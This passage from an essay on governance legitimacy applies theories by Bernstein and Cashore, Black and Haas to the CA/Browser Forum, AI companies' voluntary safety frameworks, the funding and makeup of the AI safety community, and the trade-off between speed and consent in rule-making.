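1. Companies that already come close to the standard join, because certification costs them little and sets them apart from competitors.
2. The body tries to win over everyone else. The remaining companies want easier rules, while campaigners, having seen that some companies can meet the standard, want stricter ones. Campaigners organise boycotts, and industry groups set up rival labels, which often end up copying the original's independent audits or mixed boards.
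3. Companies and campaigners stop asking whether to accept the body's authority and argue within it about what the rules should be.

No scheme had fully reached the last stage when they wrote, and they offered the account as a framework for others to test. They expected a body to have a better chance if each side could examine the other's expert evidence and weaker members could influence the results.

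Issuers in the CA/Browser Forum dropped their opposition to shorter certificate lifetimes between 2019 and 2025, but this is weak evidence of progress through these stages. Bernstein and Cashore count acceptance of a rule as political legitimacy only when it comes from respect for the body that made the rule. By the 2025 vote, Apple had shown that it could impose a limit alone, so issuers may have given in because resistance had become pointless. The Forum also has no chamber for website owners, who have to install the new certificates.

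AI companies' voluntary frameworks seem to have stalled at the second stage. The companies that joined first were already doing much of what they promised, and Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise to stop training even if other companies continue. Bernstein and Cashore mention government regulation as one way to move past this stage, though they thought it unlikely at the global level. Three American states have now passed laws that cover large developers, including some that never made a voluntary promise.

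Open procedure is a better substitute for elected authority when people can leave. A timber company that dislikes the Council's rules can choose a rival label and still sell timber. Certificate issuers have no alternative to the major browsers, and website owners depend on visitors who use them. For the Forum's rules to bind them legitimately, its procedure would need to be much more inclusive, or the browser makers would need to be accountable to someone else.

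### Legitimate to whom?

Black (2008), in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, treats legitimacy as a social fact. A regulator has it when the people it governs, and those on whose behalf it claims to govern, believe it has a right to govern. Black calls these audiences "legitimacy communities", and they often disagree. Some accept a regulator because it serves their interests, some because they think it is doing right, and some because they cannot imagine things being otherwise. Even those who judge on principle may want different things, such as fair procedure, a just goal, good results or democratic representation.

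The dispute over the EU's AI standards committee fits this account. Corporate Europe Observatory raised a question of representation by counting who sat on the committee. The Ombudsman examined how the Commission supervised the committee, which is mostly a question of procedure. The Commission defended the presence of companies by citing their technical knowledge. Each could be right by its own measure, so more facts about the committee would not necessarily end the argument.

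A regulator cannot always satisfy every audience. According to Black, ICANN, which manages internet domain names, kept changing its membership and procedures in response to competing demands and ended up with little legitimacy from anyone. The demands of an enforcer are the hardest to refuse. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, wanted the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce them. To get that help, it had to give up its blacklists of non-compliant countries, which both institutions considered unacceptable. The movements in the table made similar bargains when they gave up a pause or the right to publish.

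Black also points out that whenever one body writes a rule and another enforces it, it is hard to blame the enforcer for the rule's content or the writer for how it is applied. A legal system can make one body answerable for the whole arrangement, make every body answerable for the whole, or make each answerable only for its own part. The EU's Court of Justice came close to the first option when it relied on the Commission's control over harmonised standards to treat them as EU law. In California, the Attorney General can punish a company for breaking its framework, but nobody has to answer for a framework that was too weak.

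Black describes how legitimacy works and expressly declines to say when a regulator deserves it. Audience approval would be a poor test of which rules people ought to accept. Most web users have never heard of a root program, so their silence is not consent. As Black points out, a regulator can also ignore groups whose support it does not need, and those may be the groups a rule harms most. Audience approval still helps predict which rules will last, because a private rule-maker without legal powers depends on others choosing to cooperate.

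### Experts who raise the alarm and write the rule

Several of the norms came from the same specialists who had warned of the danger. Political scientists call such a group an epistemic community. Haas (1992) defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy they want to promote. Officials turn to these experts mainly when they are unsure which policy would serve their own interests, often after a shock.

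This gives the experts more influence than ordinary advisers have. They can define the problem, rule out some responses as unworkable and help draft the one that remains. Haas notes that their credentials also make it harder for others to join the group and limit outsiders' influence on the debate. The biologists at Asilomar controlled the agenda in this way. ARC Evals proposed a policy built around tests like its own, so demand for that kind of work would grow if companies adopted the policy.

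Haas would answer that members of an epistemic community, unlike an interest group, would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their account of the problem. The biologists partly met this standard, because they asked for looser rules once experiments suggested that the hazards were smaller, though looser rules also suited them. The mirror-life scientists provide better evidence of good faith, since some of them argued against work they had hoped to do themselves.

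ARC Evals' proposal also helps answer the charge of self-interest because it required a pause only if tests found dangerous abilities. Evaluators have gained little power from the result so far. OpenAI could still limit METR to 18 days of records after the Hugging Face hack.

The academic evidence on how such communities behave is narrower than the theory. Cross (2013) observed in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that researchers had mostly studied groups of scientists and had done little to develop the idea since 1992.

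Experts have a reason to settle their differences before they approach a government. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) warn that policymakers may treat a divided community as a set of interest groups. They credit a united group of technical and social scientists with helping to prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. A public quarrel in 2003 between two leading figures in nanotechnology, by contrast, left a caricature of the field. For AI, Stix and Maas recommend "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. This advice is good for gaining influence but does less for legitimacy, because a united front can hide disagreements that officials and the public ought to hear about.

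### Who pays for AI safety groups, and who is missing from them

The AI safety community has a narrower base than most of the movements in the table. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe it as an epistemic community that grew out of concern about human extinction and out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold it together. In 2022 the community received a large amount of money from the Future Fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt later that year. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a later proposal for a code of research conduct, repeats their concerns about heavy reliance on trust and reputation and about a small group's outsized influence on policy. In response,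 it would require researchers to share their work publicly so that outsiders can challenge it.

Donors matter more in a movement without dues-paying members, because they decide which concerns get full-time staff. A rich donor could in effect choose which dangers legislators hear about. One reply is that funding now comes from a wider range of sources. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of funding and publications, reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 in what had been a "one-donor field". Public institutes in Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere now pay for research, and venture investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups.

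That reply applies better to research than to lobbying. Government institutes are unlikely to pay campaigners to draft bills, and investors want a return. The same analysis found that funding for governance work outpaced publications, so donors may have been building policy influence before the research caught up.

Money is not the only explanation for the community's influence. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) credits it with offering officials practical proposals that fit into existing regulation and tests with numerical results. Public funding would not remove donor influence, and the other movements also had funders. Large companies pay for most open-source foundations, and the landmine campaign relied on established charities.

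The complaint about who is missing is stronger. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4% and overtook research on AI ethics. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

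Part of this result comes from the sorting method. Each paper could belong to only one category, and only the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper on racial bias would usually count as ethics, whoever wrote it. The models also read only titles and abstracts. The figures are fairly good evidence that the two subjects rarely meet in print, but weak evidence of what safety researchers care about.

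Silva's stronger point about the companies' frameworks does not depend on the count. Companies design them internally, without public deliberation, and most set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. California's law then adopted a similarly narrow idea of catastrophe, which would not cover the harm from a hiring system that unfairly rejected a million people.

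Defenders can reply that a law about rare disasters can be useful even if it ignores common injustices, because other laws can cover those. Colorado passed a separate law on AI discrimination, and the EU's AI Act addresses both subjects. This reply is fair as long as legislators pass and enforce the other laws, but Colorado postponed its law before it took effect.

AI ethics has its own gaps in representation. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) cites an analysis of 84 sets of ethical principles, most of which came from the United States and Britain and none from Africa or South America. The field also had few ways to enforce its principles, since companies' ethics boards could not veto projects and professional societies had little power to punish members. In 2020 the human-rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, an industry coalition with civil-society members, because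 it saw a shrinking role for such groups and no change in the companies' attitudes.

A more representative group might not want weaker rules on AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that AI researchers are wealthier than most people and tend to benefit from new technology, so the evidence they produce may favour its benefits over its harms. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that 59% of 2,407 paid American respondents to an online survey supported the 2023 call for a pause. However, Rethink, an effective altruist group, published the survey, and many ethics researchers were angry about the letters at the time. Even if the public supports a pause, it might choose a different list of dangers.

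The people most affected by AI could still help choose that list. Officials can bring in outsiders after experts have written a first draft, as Fredrickson did at NIH, but by then the draft may have set the categories. California and New York now define catastrophic risk in statute, so only their legislatures can widen the definition.

### Speed and consent

Apple's limit on certificate lifetimes came into force about a year after issuers had rejected a similar one, and governments signed the landmine ban about a year after Canada had called for it. Both were quick because no opponent had a veto, since Apple did not need the issuers' votes and the Oslo talks on the ban did not need consensus.

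Issuers that disagreed with Apple's rule had to follow it anyway, whereas the United States disliked the landmine treaty and did not sign it. Both routes were fast, but Apple's rule covered every issuer without their consent, while the treaty bound only states that consented, and its supporters accepted that some of the largest armies would remain outside.

Apple's choice is easier to defend because the burden was modest and a later rule could have reversed the change. Most certificate holders had to renew more often, which software can largely automate. The treaty's choice was reasonable because a landmine ban can protect people even if major powers do not join.

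A ban on superintelligence would have neither advantage. The United States and China would both have to agree, and no voting rule could speed up the more reluctant of the two.
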